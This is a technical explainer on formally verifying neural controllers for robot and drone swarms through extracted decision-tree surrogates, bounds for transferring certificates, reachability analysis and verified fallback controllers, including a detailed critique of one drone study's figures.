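A model of all the drones together would be too large, so the fourth stage checks them two at a time. Five drones form 10 pairs and seven form 21. PRISM estimates how likely each pair is to collide, and the researchers add up the results:

P(any collision) ≤ P(pair 1 collides) + P(pair 2 collides) + …

By the union bound, if each of 10 pairs collides in 0.03 percent of flights, the team collides in at most 0.3 percent. The bound holds even when collisions between different pairs are related, provided that every pair's probability is correct.

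A pair's probability depends on the other drones, because both members react to them. Farooq and Iqbal replace the other drones with statistical stand-ins. They recorded 1,000 more flights and grouped the drones' movements by situation, meaning the region of the grid, the number of neighbours and the distance. A stand-in moves as the recorded drones usually did in the same situation. The researchers count 48 situations, although 16 regions, four neighbour levels and three distance classes give 192. Among the situations that occurred, the median had 87 recorded examples.

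The stand-ins limit what the method can reveal about a team. They repeat average past behaviour, so they cannot crowd together in ways that are absent from the recordings. If a team of trees flies closer together than a team of networks, as in the earlier example of the wheeled robots, the two tree-controlled drones in the model would still meet neighbours that behave like those in the recordings.

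For three drones, the researchers could also check the whole team directly, which gave 0.10 percent, compared with 0.12 percent from the sum over pairs. For seven drones, the sum was 0.41 percent and simulation gave 0.38 percent. The full verification took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five, and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven.

The formula counts a collision only when two drones occupy the same cell at the same time, so it does not count two neighbouring drones swapping cells in one step.

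### Which properties held

The 18 properties are statements about probability, such as "the drones collide in at most 1 percent of flights". Five concern safety, six concern progress and seven concern cooperation. According to Farooq and Iqbal, the five-drone model met all but two. The drones too rarely captured all three targets within 200 steps, and they specialised in different roles in only 68.8 percent of flights, below the required 75 percent.

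The researchers simulated 10,000 flights of the original neural team and compared six of the properties to find out whether these results also hold for the networks. The table lists these six and the two safety properties they left out. The margin is the 95 percent confidence interval.

| Property | Required | Tree model | Networks | Gap in points | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
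| Boundary violation | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
| Minimum separation always kept | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
| Deadlock | at most 2% | 0.8% | not compared | – | – |
| Team always connected by radio | at least 90% | 94.3% | not compared | – | – |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
| All targets captured in 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
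| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |

Every gap in the table is larger than its margin, including the three safety gaps that Farooq and Iqbal describe as within their confidence intervals. The margins match the sampling error of 10,000 flights, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, and the tree model does differ from the neural team. The safety gaps are small, though, and the networks did better than the model predicted on all six properties.

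The "tree model" column comes from PRISM. The researchers report no simulated flights of a team that runs the trees, so the study does not measure how such a team would perform. They also left deadlock out of the comparison. Deadlock is the closest of the five safety properties to a jam, in which four or five drones may block one another. The sum over pairs covers only collisions.

A collision probability of 0.3 percent means about three collisions in every 1,000 flights. Farooq and Iqbal justify their 1 percent limit with a 1983 circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which they describe as a standard for unmanned aircraft. The current edition, the FAA's *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), is non-binding advice to pilots on spotting and avoiding other aircraft and contains no such limit. The 1 percent limit is therefore best treated as the researchers' own choice.

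### Disagreements in crowds

The finding most relevant to robot teams is that 68 percent of the disagreements occurred when a drone had at least three others within radio range. In a team of five, that is at least three of its four teammates.

This does not show that the trees are less accurate in crowds, because Farooq and Iqbal do not report how often the drones are in crowds. The trees disagree with the networks in 2.1 percent of all decisions, and 68 percent of those disagreements amount to 1.43 percent of all decisions. The next table shows the error rates for different shares of crowded decisions.

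| Share of decisions made in crowds | Error rate in crowds | Error rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 68% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 85% | 1.7% | 4.5% |

The trees would be equally accurate in and out of crowds if the drones made 68 percent of their decisions in crowds, and more accurate in crowds if that share were higher.

The starting positions give a rough estimate of the share of crowded decisions. When five drones start in random cells, a given drone has an 11 to 30 percent chance of having at least three others within 8 cells. If the share stayed in that range for the whole flight, the trees would be wrong in roughly 5 to 12 percent of crowded decisions and in less than 1 percent of the others. But the true share is probably higher, because the targets draw the drones together and their training rewards cooperation. Counting the crowded decisions in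 the existing recordings would give the exact figure.

The same gap affects the explanation for the good safety results. Only 7 percent of disagreements occurred within two cells of another drone, and Farooq and Iqbal conclude that this is why the safety properties carry over so well to the networks. But at most 11 percent of randomly placed drones have another drone that close. If close encounters are equally rare during flight, the error rate near other drones is at least about two-thirds of the average. If the drones avoid each other, encounters are rarer and the error rate is higher still. The trees may therefore make few errors near other drones mainly because drones are seldom close together.

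### The safety margin for larger teams

Farooq and Iqbal also try to show that errors in the pair estimates could not push the seven-drone team over the limit. When they halved the data behind the stand-ins, the collision estimate changed by 0.08 points. They take this as the largest possible error for one pair and multiply it by 21 pairs to get 1.68 points. They write that the total would still be well below 1 percent.

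It would not, because the error of 1.68 points alone exceeds the limit. Adding the estimate of 0.41 percent gives 2.09 percent.

The multiplication by 21 is also questionable, because the 0.08 points appear to be the change in the estimate for the whole team. If so, the total is 0.49 percent. An error of 0.08 points per pair would be about twice the highest collision probability reported for any single pair, 0.042 percent. Under either reading, one test with half the data doesn't give a worst case.

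For ten drones, they assume 0.03 percent for each of 45 pairs and get 1.35 percent, which they describe as approaching the limit, although it is above it. With the same probability per pair, eight drones would total 0.84 percent and nine would total 1.08 percent. The assumed probability may be too pessimistic, because the average per pair fell from 0.04 percent with three drones to 0.03 with five and 0.02 with seven. At the seven-drone average, ten drones would total about 0.9 percent.

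The problem grows quickly with team size. Fifty drones form 1,225 pairs, so each pair would be allowed to collide in only about eight of every million flights. Farooq and Iqbal suggest checking nearby drones as a group and then combining the groups, but they have not tried this.

### Results that conflict with each other

The count of 16 satisfied properties out of 18 should be 15. One property requires the team to capture at least three targets with a probability of at least 70 percent, and another requires it to capture all targets within 200 steps with a probability of at least 50 percent. Both describe the same event, because there are only three targets and every flight ends after 200 steps. The probability of that event is 43.8 percent, so both properties fail.

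Farooq and Iqbal also report a task success rate of 73.8 percent for the networks, but in the simulated flights the same networks captured all the targets only 48.2 percent of the time. Their reward scheme defines mission success as capturing all targets, and they do not explain why the two rates differ.

The reported 94.3 percent probability that the team stays in radio contact throughout a flight does not fit the random starts. Two drones in random cells are within 8 cells of each other about 34 percent of the time, so the chance that a given drone starts with none of the other four in range is at least 19 percent. Any such start breaks the team's contact, so the probability can't exceed 81 percent.

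The minimum separation rule has a similar problem. In about 9 percent of random starts, at least two of the five drones are in adjacent cells. If the rule requires a distance of more than one cell, those flights break it from the start, so it can hold in at most about 91 percent of flights, which is below the 97.2 percent figure. If the rule allows adjacent cells, it only forbids collisions, and the model avoids those in 99.7 percent of flights.

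One possible explanation is that the drones started in an arrangement that kept them in contact but apart, rather than in truly random positions. The collision estimate would then apply only to those starts.

### What the researchers say is missing

Farooq and Iqbal say that they verified an approximation of the networks. Their general formula for carrying a result from tree to network gives a probability above 100 percent with their numbers, so they rely on the simulated flights instead. They do not claim their collision estimate is an upper limit, because the trees, the random errors and the stand-ins are all approximate.

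They propose a stricter version that replaces each estimated probability with a range of plausible values. They expect ranges of 3 to 5 percentage points and a collision bound of about 0.8 percent, still below the limit. But with 87 examples, a 99 percent confidence range is at least 5.9 points wide, even for a movement that never occurred in the recordings, and more than 25 points wide for one that occurred half the time. The bound could therefore be well above 0.8 percent.

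The grid is another limit, because real drones move continuously. The researchers expect that a finer model would have 10 to 100 times as many states, and it would not remove the difficulty entirely. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a system controlled by a decision tree is safe, even for the simplest kind of motion. The question is decidable over a limited time, but the usual approach has to divide time into steps, which weakens the guarantee for a system that moves continuously.

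Farooq and Iqbal also tested only one radio range. They put the method's practical limit at seven or eight drones and recommend monitoring the drones during flight as well.

The guarantees do not cover drones that start close together. This is a serious restriction because real swarms often take off from one place, and most of the disagreements occurred when drones were crowded. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that users enter their own starting positions into the model and run PRISM again, without extracting new trees. But the trees, the error probabilities and the stand-ins would still come from flights that began at random positions. Before doing this, users would need to record new flights from the actual launch site and check the trees' fidelity on them.

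## If the extracted model is certified, is the network certified too?

Only if engineers can also show that the network matches the extracted model closely enough. A certificate covers the controller they checked, in the model of the world they used. Transfer is the step from there to a claim about the original network, and it rests on three premises:

1. In the model of the world, a team running the surrogate is safe.
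2. In that model, a team running the original behaves like the team running the surrogate.
3. The real world behaves like the model.

If all three are true, a team running the original network is safe in the real world, but a model checker or solver establishes only the first.

When safety is measured as a probability, each gap between the surrogate and the real system can add to the collision risk. If the surrogate's certified risk is p, the mismatch between the two controllers adds at most a, and the differences between model and world add at most b, then the real team running the original controller has a risk of at most p + a + b. With the drone study's certified risk of 0.3 percent and a limit of 1 percent, a and b can total at most 0.7 percentage points.

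How much of the extracted model's certificate carries over to the network depends on what kind of match engineers have shown between the two. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, contrasts equality on every input with agreement on a finite sample, and notes alternatives in between.

### Equality on every reading

If the extracted model and the network choose the same action for every possible sensor reading, the robots they control behave identically. Any certificate for the extracted model then also holds for the network, given the same model of the environment. Chang and colleagues rely on this when they check a decision tree that exactly matches the network in place of the network.

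Extracting a small tree doesn't guarantee that it matches the network exactly, so engineers would have to check it. Each leaf is a rule, such as "if the reading lies in this region, turn right", and the tree matches the network if every leaf's rule holds for the network. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that checking whether such a rule holds on every input of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A single reading on which a rule fails disproves it, but no known algorithm confirms true rules quickly in every case. The proof turns a logic formula into a network whose output reaches 1 only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Confirming the rule "the output stays below 1" therefore requires proving that the formula has no solution.

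Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, proved that checking whether two ReLU networks always pick the same category is equally hard. They also point out that proving the networks always agree is usually impossible over large regions after one of them has been pruned, because pruning changes its behaviour somewhere. A small tree has the same problem, since any difference from the network gives a counterexample instead of a proof.

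One way around this is to require equality only where the original network is confident, for example where it gives its chosen action a probability of at least 99 percent. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that can prove this weaker property over larger regions. But for a robot team, the guarantee doesn't cover situations where the network is less confident, which may include crowded ones.

Another way is to repair the mismatch. Engineers have tried this on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn. It was designed around a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and *Reluplex* (2017) describes how networks of less than 3 megabytes could replace the table. Here the table is the original and the networks are the surrogates. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid of the two, in which software checks whether the network gives the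 table's advice everywhere in each box of inputs. Where it cannot confirm this, the system keeps the table's entries and uses them instead.

The hybrid therefore gives the table's advice everywhere, whereas the networks alone agreed with the table only 95.4 and 95.8 percent of the time in an earlier study. The retained entries took up 162 and 39 kilobytes. The repair is possible because the original is a finite table. If the original were a neural controller, the robot would have to carry both the network and the tree and switch between them.

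### A difference bounded for every reading

If a controller outputs a number, such as a speed, it may be enough to show that the extracted model's output never differs much from the network's. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, call two networks approximately bisimilar with precision ε if their outputs differ by at most ε for every input in a given set. With ε = 0, the networks give the same outputs on that set.

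They compute ε by merging the two networks into one:

1. Place the networks side by side and feed both the same input.
2. If one has fewer layers, add layers to it that pass their numbers on unchanged.
3. Add a final layer that subtracts one output from the other.
4. Compute the set of all outputs that the merged network can produce from the given inputs, a calculation known as reachability analysis.
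5. Take the largest value in that set as ε.

If the analysis overestimates the set of outputs, ε comes out too large, which is the safe direction.

A safety proof for the surrogate carries over to the original network only if the safety margin is at least ε, the maximum difference between their outputs. Suppose a wheeled robot must never drive faster than 0.5 m/s near a neighbour, and a proof shows that the surrogate stays below 0.4 m/s. If ε is 0.05 m/s, the original stays below 0.45 m/s and is safe too. If ε is 0.15 m/s, the original might reach 0.55 m/s, so the proof doesn't show whether it is safe.

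Xiang and Shao tried this on 27 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, this time treating them as the originals. For each network, which has 300 hidden units, they trained a surrogate with 20. The property they checked is, roughly, that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They enlarged the unsafe region by ε before checking the surrogates, and they also checked the original networks directly.

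| Result from the small network | Number of networks | ε | Direct check of the large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 18 | 0.0013 to 0.0254 | Safe |
| Undecided | 6 | 0.0369 to 0.1838 | Safe |
| Undecided | 3 | 0.0018 to 0.0067 | Unsafe |

The method never certified an unsafe network. It failed to certify the six safe networks with the largest ε, where the margin was too small to cover the difference between the network and the extracted model.

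Checking the small networks first would save at most about a fifth of the time. Checking all 27 took 13 seconds, against about 2,240 seconds for the large ones, but engineers would still have to check the nine undecided networks directly, and these account for about 1,790 of the 2,240 seconds. The 13 seconds also probably leave out the calculation of ε, which has to analyse the large network as well. Bounding the difference saves time mainly when engineers can reuse one value of ε for many properties or time steps.

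If the robot takes the action with the highest score, the network and its surrogate can have close outputs and still choose different actions. If each score can be off by ε, the gap between two scores can shift by 2ε. Suppose the surrogate scores "right" at 0.52 and "forward" at 0.50, and ε is 0.02. The original network might then score "right" at 0.50 and "forward" at 0.52, and drive into the neighbour. Teuber and colleagues give examples of networks whose scores are provably close but whose choices differ. The certificate therefore has to show that the surrogate scores the dangerous action more than 2ε below its top action.

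### From one action to a whole run

A bound on single actions does not by itself limit where the robots end up. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed whole encounters between aircraft instead of single outputs, and found that the networks compressing an early version of ACAS Xu were unsafe.

Xiang and Shao (2023) extended their method to whole runs in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*. Their example is a car that must keep its distance when the car in front brakes. A network with 100 hidden units sets the acceleration every hundredth of a second, and a network with 10 units stands in for it. Their outputs differ by at most 1.0234. At each step, the method computes the range of accelerations the small network could output, widens it to allow for the difference, and works out every position and speed the cars could then reach.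 Three seconds of driving took 1.1 seconds to compute, compared with 12.4 seconds using the large network.

Their formula mistakenly widens the range by only half of 1.0234 in each direction, although their own definition requires the full amount. If the small network chose 0 and the large one chose 1, the true acceleration would lie outside the widened range. The result for this car still stands, because they also computed the reachable set of the large network, and it lies inside the one computed from the small network with the widened range. There is also ample room for error, since the cars start at least 83 metres apart and need about 52, while a constant error of 1.0234 would shift the car by only about 3 metres in three seconds.

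Engineers can also bound the distance between the two runs and widen the surrogate's reachable positions by that distance, as *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) does for a network that stands in for a more complicated safe controller. How large this distance gets depends on whether the system damps or amplifies small differences. Let each step multiply an existing difference by at most L, and let the mismatch between the controllers add at most c. After t steps the difference is at most

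c × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹).

Suppose a robot's velocities under the two controllers differ by at most 0.05 m/s and each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so c is 5 millimetres. After 200 steps, the bound is 5 centimetres if L = 0.9 and 1 metre if L = 1. If L = 1.05, the bound is over 1.7 kilometres, which is too large to be useful.

With several robots, L describes how the whole team reacts to a small difference. Robots that spread out and settle may damp the difference. In a crowd, one robot that arrives slightly earlier can make a neighbour turn the other way, and the difference can then grow quickly. The same bound on single actions may therefore give a useful bound on the run in the first case but not in the second.

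Bounding the difference between the surrogate and the network also works better for some surrogates than for others. In the earlier cart-pole example, the tree's force can be off by up to 0.2 with two leaves, but only 0.025 with 16. If the robot chooses from a short list of actions, such as the five moves of the simulated drones, the two controllers choose either the same move or different ones, so there are no small differences to bound.

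### Agreement measured on samples

Most studies of extracted models do not prove that the model equals the network or bound the difference between them for every reading. They report only the model's fidelity on recorded decisions. A simple argument shows how far a certificate for the model applies to the network when only its fidelity is known.

Take two teams of N robots. Every robot in team A runs the original, and every robot in team B runs the surrogate. Let both teams start in the same positions and meet the same chance events, such as the same gust of wind at the same moment. This construction is called a coupling. As long as each surrogate picks the action that the original would have picked, the two teams stay in identical situations, and their runs can separate only after a disagreement. If team A has a collision and team B does not, there must have been at least one disagreement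 along the way. Therefore

risk(A) ≤ risk(B) + P(at least one disagreement in the episode).

The same holds with A and B swapped, so the two risks differ by at most the chance of any disagreement. An episode has H steps, so it contains H × N decisions. Let e be the error rate, meaning the share of decisions on which the two controllers differ. By the union bound, the chance of at least one disagreement is at most H × N × e, which gives

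risk(A) ≤ risk(B) + H × N × e.

The formula that gave a probability above 100 percent in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* is a similar bound without the factor N. For five drones, 200 steps and an error rate of 2.1 percent, the full bound is about 21, so it guarantees nothing.

The error rate e has to be measured in runs where all N robots use the original network, with the same starting positions and environment as in the certificate. Runs where all N robots use the surrogate also work, because both teams go through the same situations until the first disagreement. Recordings with random actions mixed in, a grid of hand-picked states, or flights with fewer robots don't give the right rate. If the robots exchange messages, a different message also counts as a disagreement, because it changes what the other robots receive.

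Recordings of the original team are enough, even though the surrogate team can drift into situations that never occur in them, because the bound treats every episode with a disagreement as a possible collision. This makes the bound valid but also very demanding.

### Seven errors in a million

In the drone study, the certified risk is 0.7 percentage points below the limit, so disagreements may add at most that much risk, even if the model of the world is perfect. With 1,000 decisions per flight, the error rate must therefore be below 0.007 / 1,000, or 7 in a million. The drone trees had an error rate of 21,000 in a million, 3,000 times too high. For 50 drones, the error rate would have to be below 0.7 in a million.

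Engineers have to show by testing that fewer than 0.7 percent of episodes contain a disagreement. If the true share were 0.7 percent, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n episodes would be 0.993ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at 427 episodes. So they need about 430 episodes, or 430,000 decisions, without a disagreement to support the claim with 95 percent confidence.

They could also test the original directly. If its collision risk were 1 percent, the chance of n flights in a row without a collision would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at 299 flights. About 300 collision-free flights therefore support the 1 percent limit with the same confidence, without any surrogate.

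The next table repeats the calculation for other certified risks, always for five drones, 200 steps and a limit of 1 percent.

| Certified risk of the surrogate | Highest error rate allowed | Episodes needed without a disagreement | Flights needed without a collision, testing the original directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 in a million | 299 | 299 |
| 0.3% | 7 in a million | 427 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 5 in a million | 598 | 299 |
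| 0.9% | 1 in a million | 2,995 | 299 |

Transfer by sampling never needs fewer episodes than testing the network directly, because the surrogate's own risk uses up part of the limit. Its condition is also much harder to meet, since a good controller rarely collides but a small tree often disagrees with its network. It saves no flights either, because engineers can check for collisions on the same flights of the original that they use to compare the two controllers.

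The direct test can take more than 299 flights. If the original collides in 0.2 percent of flights, as the drone networks did in simulation, there is a 45 percent chance of at least one collision in 299 flights. Engineers then need 473 flights with at most one collision, or 628 with at most two. The drone study's 10,000 simulated flights are far more than enough. At a collision rate of 0.2 percent, they put the networks' risk below 0.4 percent with 95 percent confidence, in that simulator and from those starting conditions, and this result doesn't depend on the trees.

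Neither kind of sampling can support very strict limits. Earlier certification of the ACAS Xu system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which *Reluplex* describes as insufficient to prove that the networks have no faults. Even if all 1.5 million had ended safely, this would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk is below about 2 in a million encounters of the same kind. To go further, engineers need a proof that covers every input.

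### Are most disagreements harmless?

One objection is that the bound is far too pessimistic, because it counts every disagreement as a collision. Many disagreements are harmless, such as when the network and the tree steer around an obstacle on different sides. In the drone study, few disagreements occurred near another drone, and the collision rates of the tree model and the networks differed only slightly.

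The reply is right about the bound, but the certification still does not transfer to the network. Of the roughly 21 disagreements in a full-length flight, 7 percent, or about 1.5, happen near another drone. Even if only these are dangerous, the trees would exceed the bound of 0.007 dangerous disagreements per flight by a factor of about 200.

Most of the disagreements near other drones may be harmless too, but engineers can't show this with the coupling. After the first disagreement the two runs separate, and the certificate covers only the surrogate's run. To find out whether the original's run ends in a collision, engineers have to follow it to the end of the flight. If nearly every flight contains a disagreement, this amounts to testing the original directly.

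Engineers also cannot assume that errors occur only in safe situations. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) found that networks imitating the aircraft table are good at "clear of conflict", which covers a large and uniform part of the possible situations, but worse where the table advises a turn. The paper concludes that average accuracy does not describe the networks' reliability well enough.

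A better version of the reply would prove where the disagreements are. If a solver showed that the tree and the network choose the same action for every reading with another drone within three cells, and a certificate covered the tree from every arrangement in which drones first come that close, however they got there, then disagreements at larger distances could change how often drones meet but not whether they handle a meeting safely. This proof would need equality on every reading within that distance, so a fidelity figure could not replace it. Farooq and Iqbal mention tighter bounds for disagreements confined to certain regions as future work.

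### Measuring how far the runs drift apart

Counting disagreements ignores their size. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, instead measure how far whole runs drift from a surrogate's prediction. Their surrogate is a network that predicts the entire run from its starting state, so it stands in for the controller and its surroundings together. The method has four steps:

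1. Simulate many runs of the original system and train the surrogate on them.
2. Compute every state that the surrogate predicts from any allowed start.
3. Simulate fresh runs and record, for each, the largest gap between the run and the prediction, after scaling the gaps so that different quantities and time steps are comparable.
4. Sort these gaps and widen the predicted states by one near the top of the list.

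With 999 fresh runs and a target of 99 percent, step 4 uses the 990th smallest gap. The next run then stays inside the widened set with a probability of at least 99 percent, averaged over the runs that engineers might have drawn. This guarantee comes from conformal inference, a branch of statistics that makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. If the widened set contains no collision, the original's collision risk is at most 1 percent.

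Bounding only the largest gap over the whole run reduces the number of runs needed. An earlier method bounded each quantity at each time step separately and added up the chances of error. For five drones with two coordinates each and 200 steps, that makes 2,000 bounds, each of which must hold with probability 99.9995 percent. This requires about 200,000 runs, while a single bound on the largest gap requires at least 99 runs.

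This method allows a mismatch as long as its effect is small, so it suits systems that follow smooth paths. It is harder to apply to a crowd of robots. If one robot turns left where the surrogate predicted right, the gap between its predicted and actual positions is soon several robot widths, and the widened set will probably include collisions. The result is then inconclusive, even if the team is safe.

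Hashemi and colleagues also relax the premise that the world behaves like the model. They assume that real runs follow a somewhat different distribution from simulated ones and choose a larger gap in step 4 to compensate. If the difference is measured by total variation, a common choice, the correction is impossible when the difference is at least as large as the risk that the engineers want to guarantee. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 1 percent therefore requires a total variation below 1 percentage point, which is hard to establish for drones in wind. *PCA-DDReach* (2025), a later version, uses the same correction.

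### Other starting layouts and other team sizes

The certified risk of 0.3 percent is an average over random starting positions, so it can be low even if some rare layouts always end in a collision. For example, on a 20 × 20 grid, random placement puts all five drones inside a given block of 5 × 5 cells about once in a million flights. Counting every possible position of the block, such starts make up less than 0.03 percent of all flights. The certified risk could still be 0.3 percent even if the drones collided every time they started this way.

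A certificate that holds from every starting state in some set, like the one Chang and colleagues sought for MountainCar, applies however the starting state is chosen from that set. It does not cover starting states outside the set.

Changing the number of robots changes the system. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) illustrates this with robots attacking a position defended by a robot cannon. The attackers must pass through one of two waypoints. The cannon can block one waypoint with a pulse and fire at the other, and each shot destroys at least one robot there. A single attacker can never get through, but if two move to the open waypoint together, one shot may destroy only one of them, and the other can reach the target. A correct proof that the position is safe against one attacker therefore doesn't establish that it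 is safe against two.

Felli and colleagues therefore search for proofs that hold for any number of robots. Each robot follows one of a few templates, which are finite-state machines that can also test conditions on the rest of the team. Their method starts from a description of the unsafe situation that doesn't fix the team size, such as "some robot has reached the target", and works backward to the situations that could lead to it. If the search finds every such situation and none is a possible starting point, the team is safe at every size. The search is guaranteed to finish only if the templates' conditions and the unsafe situation have a restricted form. Other methods look for a cutoff, a team size beyond which adding robots cannot cause new kinds of failure, but a cutoff does not always exist.

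An extracted state machine is closer to such a template than a neural network is, so a proof for every team size may be possible for the surrogate. The proof carries over to the original network only if the two match at every team size. They do if they choose the same action on every reading, regardless of how many robots produced it. A bound on the difference between their actions also holds for larger teams if it covers every reading those teams can produce, but engineers have to recalculate how the differences grow over a run. An error rate measured on flights of five drones applies only to that team size.

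## When is it better to run the extracted model or to check the network directly?

Running the extracted model is better if engineers can accept its lower performance, because its certificate then applies to the controller that runs on the robot. Checking the network directly is better if it controls a single robot in a setting simple enough to model. If engineers need the network's performance but cannot check the network, they can keep it and add a verified program that takes over near unsafe states. None of the methods below has certified a neural controller for a large swarm.

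### Running the extracted model

To transfer a certificate from an extracted surrogate, such as a decision tree, to the network, engineers must show that the two behave alike, which is very hard. Running the surrogate itself avoids this problem. If a tree is good enough to serve as evidence about the network, it should be good enough to control the robot. If the tree performs badly in some situations where the network does well, the two behave differently, so the tree's certificate is weak evidence about the network in those situations.

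A tree is also easier to repair. Bastani and colleagues fixed their Pong tree by adding one test. Correcting one case in a network usually means retraining it, which can change its behaviour in other cases.

The main drawback of running the extracted model is worse performance. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, extracted verified programs from neural controllers for 15 simulated systems. In all 15, the program alone took longer to bring the system to a steady state than the network with the program as a backup. The difference was under 3 percent for a motor, but a cart-pole needed 1,913 steps instead of 681, and a simulated car needed 514 instead of 146.

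Trees with fixed outputs also make a robot chatter. The programs avoid this within each branch by computing the action with a linear formula, but they are hard to read. In one pendulum program with three branches, each action is a simple sum, such as −17.3 times the angle minus 10.1 times the angular velocity, but the condition for using it is a polynomial with 13 terms.

A robot must also be able to run the surrogate with its own sensors, which rules out the trees in Farooq and Iqbal's drone study.

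### Keeping the network and adding a verified fallback

Zhu and colleagues point out that a safety proof for an extracted program does not carry over to its network. They therefore let the network control the system and use the program as a fallback, also known as a shield. Their method is called inductive synthesis because it builds the program from examples, including starting states that earlier attempts could not prove safe. It works as follows:

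1. Choose a simple form for the program. Here the action is a weighted sum of the sensor readings.
2. Run the program in a simulator, compare its actions with the network's, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference. Reaching an unsafe state brings a large penalty.
3. Search for a safe region that the program never leaves. A solver looks for a polynomial E that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases while the program is in control. A run that starts at or below zero can then never become unsafe.
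4. If the solver finds no such polynomial, halve the range of starting states and return to step 2.
5. If it finds one, pick a starting state that no safe region covers yet and repeat the process. The finished program has one rule for each region.
6. During operation, predict the state that the network's next action would lead to. If it lies in a safe region, carry out the action. Otherwise, use the program's action.

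If the prediction is right, Step 6 keeps the system safe however bad the network is, so fidelity affects only how often the program interrupts the network.

In one test, a pendulum had to stay within 30 degrees of upright, a stricter limit than the network had trained for. Over 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, the network alone broke the limits 41 times. With the fallback, it never broke them, and the program overrode only 414 of the 5 million decisions.

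A new fallback program is also quicker to make than a new network. When the researchers lengthened a cart-pole's pole by 15 cm, they needed about four minutes to produce a new program, while training the network had taken at least 25.

The largest team in these tests was a platoon of eight cars that had to keep a safe distance from one another. The network alone failed in 40 of 1,000 runs, and the fallback prevented all of these failures. It intervened 1,080 times, because the network often chose another unsafe action right after a correction. Producing the program took about 20 minutes. With polynomials of degree 8 instead of 4, the solver found no safe region for the platoon within two hours.

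The guarantee requires that the equations of motion are known and that outside disturbances such as wind are limited. The check in step 6 also needs the state of the whole system, which is 16 variables for the platoon. A robot in a swarm senses only its neighbours, so it cannot tell whether the whole team is about to leave the safe region. It also doesn't know what the other robots will do in the same step.

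### When the network is rewarded for speed

Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a useful fallback is harder to extract if the network has goals besides safety. They trained one pendulum network only to stay safe and another to stay safe and keep moving, then extracted 50 linear controllers from each and tried to verify them with Zhu and colleagues' tool.

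| Reward during training | Extracted controllers that passed verification |
|---|---|
| Safety only | 35 of 50 |
| Safety and speed | 0 of 50 |

This is likely because the controllers copied a network that keeps the pendulum swinging, while the proof works best for a controller that brings it to rest. The evidence is one experiment on a very simple system, but the problem probably affects robot teams too, because almost all of them have to do more than avoid collisions. The drones in Farooq and Iqbal's study, for example, earned most of their reward by capturing targets.

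Xiong and Jagannathan therefore built the fallback without using the network. They generated simple controllers with a standard method for stabilising systems, then searched for a sequence of them that keeps the system safe for 500 or 1,000 steps. They also kept the fallback active during training, when the protected networks caused no safety violations. These networks ended up with a higher reward than unprotected ones on 19 of 24 test systems.

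This approach verified systems with up to 896 variables, but the largest consists of 32 simulated helicopters that do not affect one another, so this result is weak evidence of how well the approach would handle swarms. The largest interacting group is again a platoon of eight cars, which took about three seconds to verify. The method also works only for linear motion, or for motion that engineers can approximate as linear with a known error.

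### Extracting, checking and retraining

A failed check can also be used to improve the extracted model or the network. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, built a loop that does this for recurrent networks:

1. Extract a state machine from the network by rounding its hidden state, as Koul and colleagues did. This machine can choose its actions at random, with set probabilities.
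2. Combine the machine with a finite model of the task, and use a model checker to compute the probability of success.
3. If the probability is too low, find the critical situations, meaning the combinations of memory state and position that cause the failure.
4. Measure how random the machine's choices are in those situations, on a scale from 0 (always the same action) to 1 (all actions equally likely).
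5. If the choices are mostly random, retrain the network on examples that start from the critical situations. Otherwise, give the machine more memory states.
6. Extract a new machine and check it again.

The rule in step 5 distinguishes two causes of failure. If the machine chooses at random in a critical situation, the network has probably not learned what to do there. If the machine consistently chooses the wrong action, the machine may have too few memory states to reproduce the network's behaviour.

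In one small example, a robot must reach a target with probability at least 0.9, but it cannot tell three of its positions apart. A machine with one memory state always goes up and succeeds with probability one third. Because its choices are not random, the loop adds a memory state. The new machine alternates between up and down and meets the requirement.

On the largest test, a grid task with 160,000 states, the method produced a machine with nine memory states. The machine had a 0.98 probability of reaching the target without hitting an obstacle, and the whole process took a little over two hours. Carr and colleagues describe their results as within 2 percent of the optimum, but on two of the smaller problems, their own figures show costs 9 and 10 percent higher than those of the best conventional solver.

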